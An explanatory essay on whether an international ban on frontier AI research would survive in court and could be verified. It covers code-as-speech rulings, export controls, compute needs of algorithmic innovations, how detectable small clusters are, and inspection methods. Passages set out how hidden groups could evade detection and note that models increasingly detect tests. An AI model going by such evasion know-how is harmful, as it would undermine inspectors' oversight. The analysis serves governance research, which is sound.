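AI researchers publish code as well as papers, and the main rulings on code come from 1990s disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that it was a munition, so he would need an export licence for his paper, his source code (the program as people write and read it) and his instructions in English. They later dropped the claim that the paper needed a licence. Putting the code on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could read it.

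In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked basic safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline for deciding applications referred to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

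The ruling was narrow. The judges said that much software is not expressive, and the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger. But the judges also warned that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from products, seemed to go to the heart of what the First Amendment protects, and that warning fits AI research closely. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling computers, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

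*Bernstein* is at most persuasive authority, because it is no longer a precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never decided the case.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code but might need a licence for the electronic version. The court said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would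 reduce them directly and materially. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider a new version of the export rules, without striking the rules down. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states.

Under this reasoning, the First Amendment probably protects a training algorithm written in an ordinary programming language, as Mark and Scher accept. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, because people don't use them to explain ideas to one another. They compare weights to object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs, and mistakenly state that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The judges expressly gave no opinion on it, since Snuffle didn't include any. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosts the paper, cautions on its page *Constitutional Law and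 AI Governance* that the analysis is a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

Commentators disagree about whether weights are protected speech. An essay in Lawfare argues against a general right to distribute them, but describes a submission by the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warning that courts might find export controls on published weights unconstitutional. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that export controls on AI models restrict protected speech. Mark and Scher's comparison of weights to object code is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it. If Mark and Scher are right, American law gives the strongest protection to written methods, which a research ban would most need to control, and the weakest to weights and chips.

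### Secrets from birth

In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal district judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which the government considered a scientific secret. The judge reasoned in *United States v. The Progressive* that information this destructive could threaten life itself and, with it, the right to free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar information.

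As Mark and Scher explain, no higher court reviewed the order, so the case shows that a judge can allow a prior restraint on technical information but doesn't require other judges to do so. The judge was also dealing with a specific weapon and had decades of evidence about its effects. The outcome supports the objection that rules would be evaded, because an order against one publisher was useless once another had printed the information. A secrecy law works best when few people have the secret and nobody else is close to working it out.

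The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. The same rule covers information about producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium, and using it to produce energy. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Prosecutors also have to enforce a secrecy law case by case, and they may avoid a trial because the evidence could reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing Israel documents that included restricted data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of using the Atomic Energy Act. Under an AI version of the law, an engineer could also create a secret without realising it, because many of the restricted methods appear in ordinary software.

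The Invention Secrecy Act is milder. A secrecy order doesn't forbid inventors to continue their research, and they can claim compensation for losses. An AI company can avoid the Act by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

### The exemption for fundamental research

The "deemed export" rule on sharing technology with foreign colleagues exempts fundamental research, which means basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, set a similar policy for federally funded research. Under the directive, the government should classify the work if national security requires control of the results, and otherwise leave publication unrestricted unless a statute provides for limits.

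This exception is a policy choice, and the government can narrow it. In the 1990s, the government denied the exception to encryption software, which is partly why Bernstein needed a licence. It could try the same with AI training methods, but it would then face the constitutional arguments Bernstein raised.

The exception is poorly suited to a research ban. A university team that intends to publish its efficient training algorithm can usually share its work with foreign colleagues, while a company that keeps the same algorithm proprietary can't rely on the exception. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep American technology from foreign rivals, since they can already read published research. But a government trying to stop dangerous methods from existing anywhere would worry about the published algorithm at least as much as the secret one.

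In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic under export law to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone. *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

The order may have gone beyond the department's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer never sees the technology itself, so the company has not exported it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on similar grounds. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on thousands of such answers. The essay considers that argument a stretch. People can also work out source code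 from object code, with difficulty, yet the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude object code.

The argument is much weaker for employees who work directly with a model's weights, which according to the essay probably do count as technology. A foreign researcher at an American company might therefore need a licence to do part of the job. Cremean (2025), a law student's article on the statute behind the export rules, argues that courts will generally uphold agencies' decisions under it. If so, the government already has considerable power over who takes part in frontier research. In June the government also avoided the definition problem by naming two models in a letter, but it could not do this for methods that nobody has discovered yet.

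### Experiments, funding and reports

Banning an experiment is easier to defend in court than banning a paper about it. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general constitutional right to experiment, and American law already restricts work with dangerous pathogens and human subjects. When a law restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to the ideas that conduct expresses, courts usually ask whether the law serves an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A cap on the compute used in a training run fits this description fairly well, because it applies regardless of which idea researchers are testing.

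AI complicates the distinction because researchers write code to run experiments. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment protects the written code, but that doesn't give anyone a right to run it on a thousand chips. A law against running certain experiments therefore has a better chance of being upheld than a law against writing the program. But if the law picked out experiments by the theory they tested, a challenger could argue that the government was really trying to suppress the theory.

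The distinction could become more important as AI systems do more of the research. Scher argues that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with AI as those people's speech, but doubt courts will give AI systems their own speech rights. A rule against letting AI agents run certain training experiments would probably be easier to defend than a rule against publishing what the agents found.

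Vagueness would be a problem even for a ban on experiments. American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A ban on research that "significantly advances AI towards superintelligence" would be vulnerable to this challenge, while a ban on unlicensed training runs above 10²⁴ operations would not. Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of major economic and political importance.

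The government has more freedom when it pays for the research. It can decline to fund work on general-purpose training algorithms and require grant holders to spend the money on something else. It generally can't use a grant to control what researchers say outside the funded project, as the Supreme Court held in a 2013 case about grants for fighting AIDS. Its control over what they publish from the project itself may also be limited. In 1991 a federal district court sided with Stanford University against a contract clause that let health officials block publication of preliminary results from artificial heart research. Funding conditions are therefore the legally safest way to stop particular work, but they would hardly affect companies that pay for their own research.

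Companies can also challenge a duty to report. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. LawAI reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, but warned that xAI might still win its argument that the law forces it to speak. xAI appealed. A confidential report to inspectors would be a different case from a public statement, but the dispute suggests that even mild rules on AI research would end up in court.

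Signing a treaty wouldn't remove these obstacles. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't give the government powers that the Constitution denies it. The United States could therefore promise China that it would ban the publication of certain methods, and its own courts could then refuse to enforce the ban. A treaty that relied mainly on limits to training runs and experiments would be less likely to fail this way.

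### Europe and China

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and academic freedom. The Charter allows limits on these rights if they are set out in law, leave the core of the rights intact, and are proportionate and necessary for a legitimate aim. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. In 2020 the EU's highest court relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had led the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna.

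European judges would weigh an AI research ban against the danger it addresses, without the strong American presumption against stopping publication in advance. Germany's example suggests that a narrow ban could survive, since its constitution protects freedom of research, yet using human embryos for research is a crime there. Courts might accept a ban on particular AI experiments on the same reasoning if the government had good evidence of the risk. A ban on discussing or teaching those experiments would be harder to justify as proportionate.

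Chinese researchers would have much less chance of stopping a ban in court. China's constitution mentions the freedom to do scientific research, but it also forbids citizens to use their freedoms against the interests of the state, and Chinese courts can't strike down national laws as unconstitutional. China's law on scientific and technological progress, revised in 2021, already prohibits research that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates research ethics. These terms are broad enough that officials could close a project without first defining dangerous AI research. But the United States and China would need a common definition for a treaty, because American negotiators could not tell from a phrase like "the public interest" which research China had agreed to stop.

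## Does AI research leave traces that a government can see?

A ban on research is hard to enforce if the authorities can't find the people who break it. McGinnis thought the authorities would often fail to find them, since AI researchers could work in a garage. But even a secret project needs chips to run its experiments and people who know what to try, and a government could look for both.

### How small the experiments are

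*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s. It covered 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight Nvidia P100s, older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth that of one H100.

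About half of the innovations would also have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, though some of these needed more than a few chips. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, took hardly any operations but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Eight H100s draw less than 6 kilowatts, less than many home chargers for electric cars. Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters, although he didn't study the question in detail.

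Barnett's hardware estimate is less certain than it looks, because he has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, and ten of those 13 were large, taking more than 10²² operations each. Still, a patient group could do a lot with eight H100s. The chips could perform 10²² operations in about two weeks, and in a little more than seven months they could perform the 1.6 × 10²³ that DeepSeek used to develop multi-head latent attention, a technique that saves memory.

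The counts also leave out unpublished failed experiments, so researchers used more compute than the counts show. But Barnett points out that researchers with few chips would waste less, and could perhaps have made the same discoveries with less compute than he counted. He also left out closed laboratories and post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training generally took less compute than pre-training when he wrote, but it has become much more important since.

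The experiments are getting bigger. Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to find than eight H100s. But the trend may only mean that researchers use more chips when they have them.

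### Whether small experiments are enough

A small experiment is useful to a hidden group only if it shows which ideas will work in a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models of up to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They removed newer components from a transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and together they made less than a tenfold difference.

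The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, grew with scale. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extrapolation, even an early transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of notable models in 2023.

The other change that mattered more at large scale corrected how developers divided their compute between model size and data. A 2020 study had recommended making models much bigger while adding relatively little data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase both equally. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from small experiments. On a log scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. They conclude that a limit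 on compute would also make the best methods harder to discover, since some would show little benefit in a small test.

Scher cites people who train large models and report that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, quotes a GPT-4.5 developer making a similar point in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If they are right, a hidden group would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster or have to gamble on ideas it hasn't tested at scale.

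But only one of the two big changes, the Chinchilla result, is a good example of a discovery that needed scale. It took about 10²³ operations. Google's researchers developed the other, the transformer, on hardware that a government could not detect today, and its advantage was already clear in small tests.

"Large scale" in this study is also fairly small. The 2023 scale is about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s could perform in about ten days. A hidden group could therefore test its ideas at every scale in the study, including the ones reached by extrapolation. It could not check whether a method still works at 10²⁵ operations, and the study doesn't show how often that matters. Epoch AI criticises the extrapolation, which extends about five orders of magnitude beyond some of the experiments.

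*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were building ever larger models. Researchers with only a few chips would look for different methods, and nobody knows how many exist.

### Training is much easier to see

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 chips draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find such a site from its size and power use, even if its owner hadn't announced it. They are less confident that smaller sites could be found.

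| Cluster, in H100s | What it is enough for | How hard to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Developing about half of the innovations Barnett studied | Effectively undetectable |
| 16 | The most that the draft agreement allows outside monitored sites | Challenging |
| 1,000 | The median innovation in 2028, if the trend continues | Unclear |
| 10,000 | Training a frontier model (low figure) | Probably easy |
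| 100,000 | Training a frontier model (high figure) | Easy |

These are informed guesses, since nobody has tested whether an intelligence service could find a set of hidden data centres. DeepSeek-V3 is a possible counterexample. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 30.8 million for a version of Llama 3 that performed no better. DeepSeek-V3's total is equivalent to about 2,000 chips running for two months. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but if the numbers are right, a company trained a model near the frontier on a cluster that a government might have missed.

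A cluster of that size falls further behind the frontier each year, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The most advanced project in the world is therefore becoming easier to see, but an attempt to match only an older model is getting harder to detect.

### How many people matter

The estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies is near the low end of Scher and colleagues' range. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Ten large hardware companies, including TSMC and Nvidia, employ nearly 900,000 people, though only a small part of them do core technical work on AI chips. The top of the range, tens of millions, comes from counts of people with basic knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8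 million people have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course.

Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, based on a judgment about who might plausibly make a difference. The conference count is of the same order of magnitude. A government could probably keep track of where that many people work, but it could not do so for everyone who has taken an online course.

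The list of 36 innovations gives a rough idea of whom a government would need to watch. Barnett classifies seven of them as academic, including FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the transformer's central calculation. A government that watched only company laboratories would therefore have missed about a fifth of the list. Companies tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, so the real academic share may be higher.

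Training a very large model takes rarer skills. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget. If a few dozen of them left their jobs at once and stopped talking to former colleagues, someone would probably notice. Barnett argues that this would make it hard for a government to staff a secret programme with top researchers. But a state could train new people over several years, and some of the best researchers already work for companies with close ties to their governments.

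The number of people involved is least useful as a sign of AI research when the group is very small. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware might escape notice. Without other researchers' open work to learn from, such a group would probably fail, but it could keep trying for a long time.

### How fast the gap closes

A cluster too small to be dangerous today may become dangerous as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Published estimates of this reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year.

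The low figure is the one Ho and colleagues reached in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and data, and that both effects grow exponentially over time. The growth rates that best fitted the models implied that compute needs fell to about a third each year.

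The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement. For each level of performance on a set of benchmarks, the paper draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold in an average weighted by the author's judgment of which lines to trust. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

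The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The higher ones include post-training and come from years when developers were spending heavily on better data. Some newer models also learned from the outputs of larger ones (distillation), and the usual counts leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Developers may also have prepared their models for the benchmarks. Because there are few models at each level of performance, a single unusual pair can produce an absurd rate, such as the fall of 30,000-fold a year implied by one line Epoch AI found.

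The lower estimates also have problems. The formula wrongly treats all developers as equally good at any given time, and one critic calculated that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. The estimates also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues get growth of about 2.1-fold a year when they compare models with the old LSTM. When they compare a current design called mixture of experts with an ordinary transformer, they get a constant twofold advantage, with no yearly growth.

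Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times as much compute as the largest unmonitored cluster can supply in a year. Under the draft agreement, that cluster would have sixteen H100s and could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, so the model would need about 5 × 10²⁵. The number of years until the cluster is big enough is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate.

| Source of the rate | Fall in compute needed per year | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
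| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured from the LSTM | 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into one scale, gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 2.6 years. Even the slowest rate in the table would close it within a decade.

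However, the fastest rates probably don't apply to a hidden group trying to build something new. They describe how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody already has, often by learning from the leader's published methods or its model's outputs. If a worldwide ban stopped everyone before the dangerous model existed, there would be no such model to distil. The fast rates would be more relevant if a company had already built it, or if a state built it in secret and the weights leaked. Leading companies can also slow others down by keeping their methods secret, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes.

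A research ban that removed 90 percent of the effort would also slow the rate. Even at 60-fold, closing the gap would then take about 11 years if progress slowed in proportion to effort, or about three and a half years if it slowed with the square root of effort. Three and a half years is uncomfortably short for a treaty that might have to last decades, which is a good reason to measure the true rate better before relying on a particular cap.

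### When AI systems do the research

A government will learn less from headcounts if AI systems do most of the work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. That figure doesn't cover decisions about what to build. In September the company published a broader measure in a post on the pace of AI development, saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, with people still supervising.

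Anthropic's staff divided their work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings for particular tasks.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both companies benefit from looking advanced, and neither figure shows how much faster research is going. But if the figures are even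 roughly right, a small team can already do work that recently needed a larger one.

If AI could automate the work of human researchers, a hidden project would leave much less evidence through its staff. It wouldn't have to recruit dozens of well-known researchers, and it would have fewer employees who might resign or talk to journalists. Barnett thinks that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

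The copies still need chips, though Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few. A hidden group with sixteen H100s could therefore run some automated researchers, but a company with 100,000 could run about 6,000 times as many. The hidden group would also have to divide its chips between running the researchers and testing their ideas.

Tadepalli models a situation much like this one, with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people, and asks whether AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating rate. For that to happen, AI must take over more kinds of research task fast enough that the tasks left to people don't slow down the rest. The work each chip does on the tasks AI already performs must also grow fast enough, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

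Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that AI is probably taking over tasks quickly enough. Chip efficiency must also at least double each time total research effort doubles, and his central estimate is that it grows 2.1-fold, a much narrower margin. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases, a figure he warns against reading as a probability.

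A hidden group's prospects are probably worse than that, because the model counts the compute that runs the automated researchers but not the compute for experiments or for training the next model. A group with sixteen chips would have too little for either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also argues that if better algorithms mostly help at large scale, automated researchers could invent them quickly and still gain little until they had enough chips to use them.

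Scher and colleagues thought people could safely keep using existing models because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much. That is harder to believe of the models Anthropic and OpenAI were using a year later. If such models became widely available, a government would have to monitor the chips that run AI as well as the chips that train it, including clusters small enough to fit in a garage.

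## How could inspectors check that banned research has stopped?

Many of the experiments behind AI progress need so few chips that inspectors couldn't rely on finding the hardware. They would also have to learn what researchers are doing, whether from the researchers, their code, or the large data centres their work eventually needs. Of Scher's 28 methods for checking a research ban, eight are for finding secret projects, twelve are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five are for checking how declared chips are used, and three are for keeping dangerous AI systems, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher uses "restricted research" to mean only banned research, but in the draft agreement the term also covers controlled research, which stays legal under monitoring.

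Scher ranked the methods within each group by informally weighing their effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy, but he did not test them. He considered three kinds of violator, namely a government with a secret programme, a well-known AI company that generally obeys the law, and an academic or small group with few resources. Most other researchers would probably obey a criminal law, and Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on researchers believing that the authorities would catch violators.

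### A secret state programme

A secret state programme would be the hardest to catch, because the government responsible for enforcing the ban would be breaking it. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find one.

A whistleblower might be a researcher who knows about banned experiments, or a technician who maintains a data centre missing from the country's declarations. Either would find it hard to reach foreign inspectors without the government noticing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could require each government to send relevant staff regularly to a building that inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the government couldn't tell who had reported something. Staff could also check the official declarations about their own work and point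 out anything that doesn't match what they know.

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, leaving out Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person on a secret project of GPT-4's size had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 percent. With only 30 people, it would be 26 percent. If the government chose staff carefully enough to lower each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 percent, even a project with 287 people would have only a 25 percent chance of a report each year. Nobody knows the real chances, but the loyalty of the staff matters as much as their number.

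The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to make people more likely to report violations. It would cancel any contract term that stops someone from reporting one, and would have member states offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families. A government that mistreated a whistleblower would be violating the agreement.

Scher also suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. It awarded $255 million in the 2024 financial year, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). The next year it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

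Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and some 12,000 of them came from two people. Because rewards come out of penalties, good information can also earn nothing. One whistleblower substantially advanced an investigation that year but received no payment, since the SEC hadn't collected anything when it made the award. A secret state programme would probably produce no fine to share, so other governments would have to fund the reward. Money may also matter less to someone who risks prison or death, so asylum is probably the more important offer.

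Leaders could encourage staff to report banned research by saying publicly that it is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, and their reports filled nearly 700 pages. A leader who had secretly approved a banned AI programme could make the same public statement, but the statement would still give the programme's staff a reason to disobey.

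Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected government's help. They would start with people and organisations that have the skills for the banned research, and look for unusual hiring, chip rentals or communications. If several prominent researchers stopped publishing while a ministry rented a large number of chips, analysts would have reason to look more closely. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 expressly allowed the parties to monitor each other with satellites and other means, and forbade them to interfere with that monitoring.

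Intelligence agencies have a mixed record on secret weapons programmes, and a 2004 British review that Scher cites covers both successes and failures. They helped to expose Libya's nuclear programme and the smuggling network that supplied it. But before invading Iraq in 2003, Britain and the United States wrongly judged that it had chemical and biological weapons. A similar mistake about AI could destroy a treaty that both sides were obeying. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than a weapons programme, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centres and chips.

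Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials about what they have done since the ban began, and compare their answers with one another and with the declarations. An official from the researcher's country might attend to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. A contradiction would justify further investigation, but a small group of well-prepared people might all tell the same false story.

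Scher would fund research into better lie detection for these interviews. The CIA and the National Security Agency use the polygraph on all their staff, but it has never had good scientific support as a screening tool. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their position seems wiser, since any government could use a reliable lie detector to question its opponents.

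### Inspections on demand

If a tip or an intelligence report points to a particular building, inspectors need the authority to enter and search it. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. Researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so a search of files and computers could find evidence even if the chips had been removed.

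His model is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member state demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The accused state has no right to refuse, though the convention's governing council can stop a frivolous request by a three-quarters vote. The accused state can also delay access for up to four and a half days after the inspectors reach the country, and can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the accusation. That delay would be a bigger problem for AI inspections, because much of the evidence consists of computer files, which can be deleted faster than a chemical plant can be cleaned up.

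No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, though states have often suspected one another. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations during the first five years without requesting one. In April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. A law journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

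States have preferred milder steps than challenge inspections. The convention lets them ask another member to clarify a suspicious situation. Several asked Russia about the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who they believe was poisoned in custody, and Ukraine (2026) supported their request. Governments may avoid challenge inspections because requesting one could reveal their intelligence sources, provoke a demand in return, or make them look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The same worries would apply to AI. The right to demand an inspection might still deter some violations even if no state uses it, but nobody can say how many.

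Routine inspections are much more common. According to the American Chemical Society, the organisation that enforces the convention carried out over 5,500 of them between April 1997 and June 2014. They mainly check that a state's declarations are true, so they can miss sites that the state doesn't declare, as may have happened in Syria. Its former government declared 26 sites related to chemical weapons. After it fell, inspectors received information that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors haven't confirmed most of these yet, but their visits in 2025 found at least two locations that Syria may have had to declare.

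The draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each member state, unless the Executive Council agrees by consensus to change the number. At that rate, inspectors would need five years to visit 100 suspicious sites in one country. The limit protects governments from harassment, but it means inspectors would need fairly good information before asking to visit a site. Military sites are a further difficulty, because states guard them closely whether or not they contain AI research.

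### A known company

Inspectors would know where to find an established AI company, and most of its staff would probably want to stay within the law. Under the draft agreement, the company could keep running its existing models but would have to stop making better ones. Inspectors would have to tell these two activities apart without exposing the company's secrets.

Scher thinks automated checks would work best. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. If an engineer wrote a more efficient training algorithm, the system would alert the inspectors to a new training method without showing them the code. A person would look at the details only after such a warning.

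For this to work, inspectors would have to be sure that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it or tampered with it. They would also have to investigate its false alarms. If engineers made 10,000 changes to the code each week and the system wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to look into 100 innocent changes a week. Code review also can't catch experiments run on computers outside the company.

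Full-time auditors could notice some of what the software missed. They would sit in on meetings, talk to staff and ask for records. They would have reason to investigate a team that used far more chips than its official project needed, or a manager who couldn't explain what an experiment was for. Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country to observe daily operations.

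Those inspectors can miss serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over several years while inspectors were stationed there. An auditor at an AI company would have more trouble spotting warning signs. A reactor should do much the same thing every day, so anything unusual is a warning, but researchers are supposed to try new things.

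Reviewing large training runs could catch some research that had gone undetected. Before a company trained a model on a monitored cluster, it would give inspectors the code. The inspectors would check whether each method was known before the ban or irrelevant to frontier AI. If they found a new and relevant method, they would stop the run and ask where the method came from.

Scher values this check because it also hampers secret projects. A small hidden group might invent a better training algorithm on a few chips, but it would have trouble using it at full scale without access to a large data centre. If inspectors monitored all the known ones, the group would need a large one of its own. However, the check would not catch training in a hidden data centre, and better training data is harder to recognise than a new algorithm. Scher says methods for proving which data a company used to train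 a model need more research.

Inspectors could also test the company's models periodically. If the ban on research and the cap on compute both worked, the models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain would suggest that someone had broken a rule. But researchers can't yet predict precisely how much a given change will improve a model, and models are getting better at detecting tests. A surprising score would therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

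A cheaper method is to require at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that the company is doing no banned research. American law already makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher thinks signatures would be useless against a highly competent violator. They could still help with an ordinary company, because an employee who might have kept quiet about a violation would have to either lie or refuse to sign.

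### An academic or a small group

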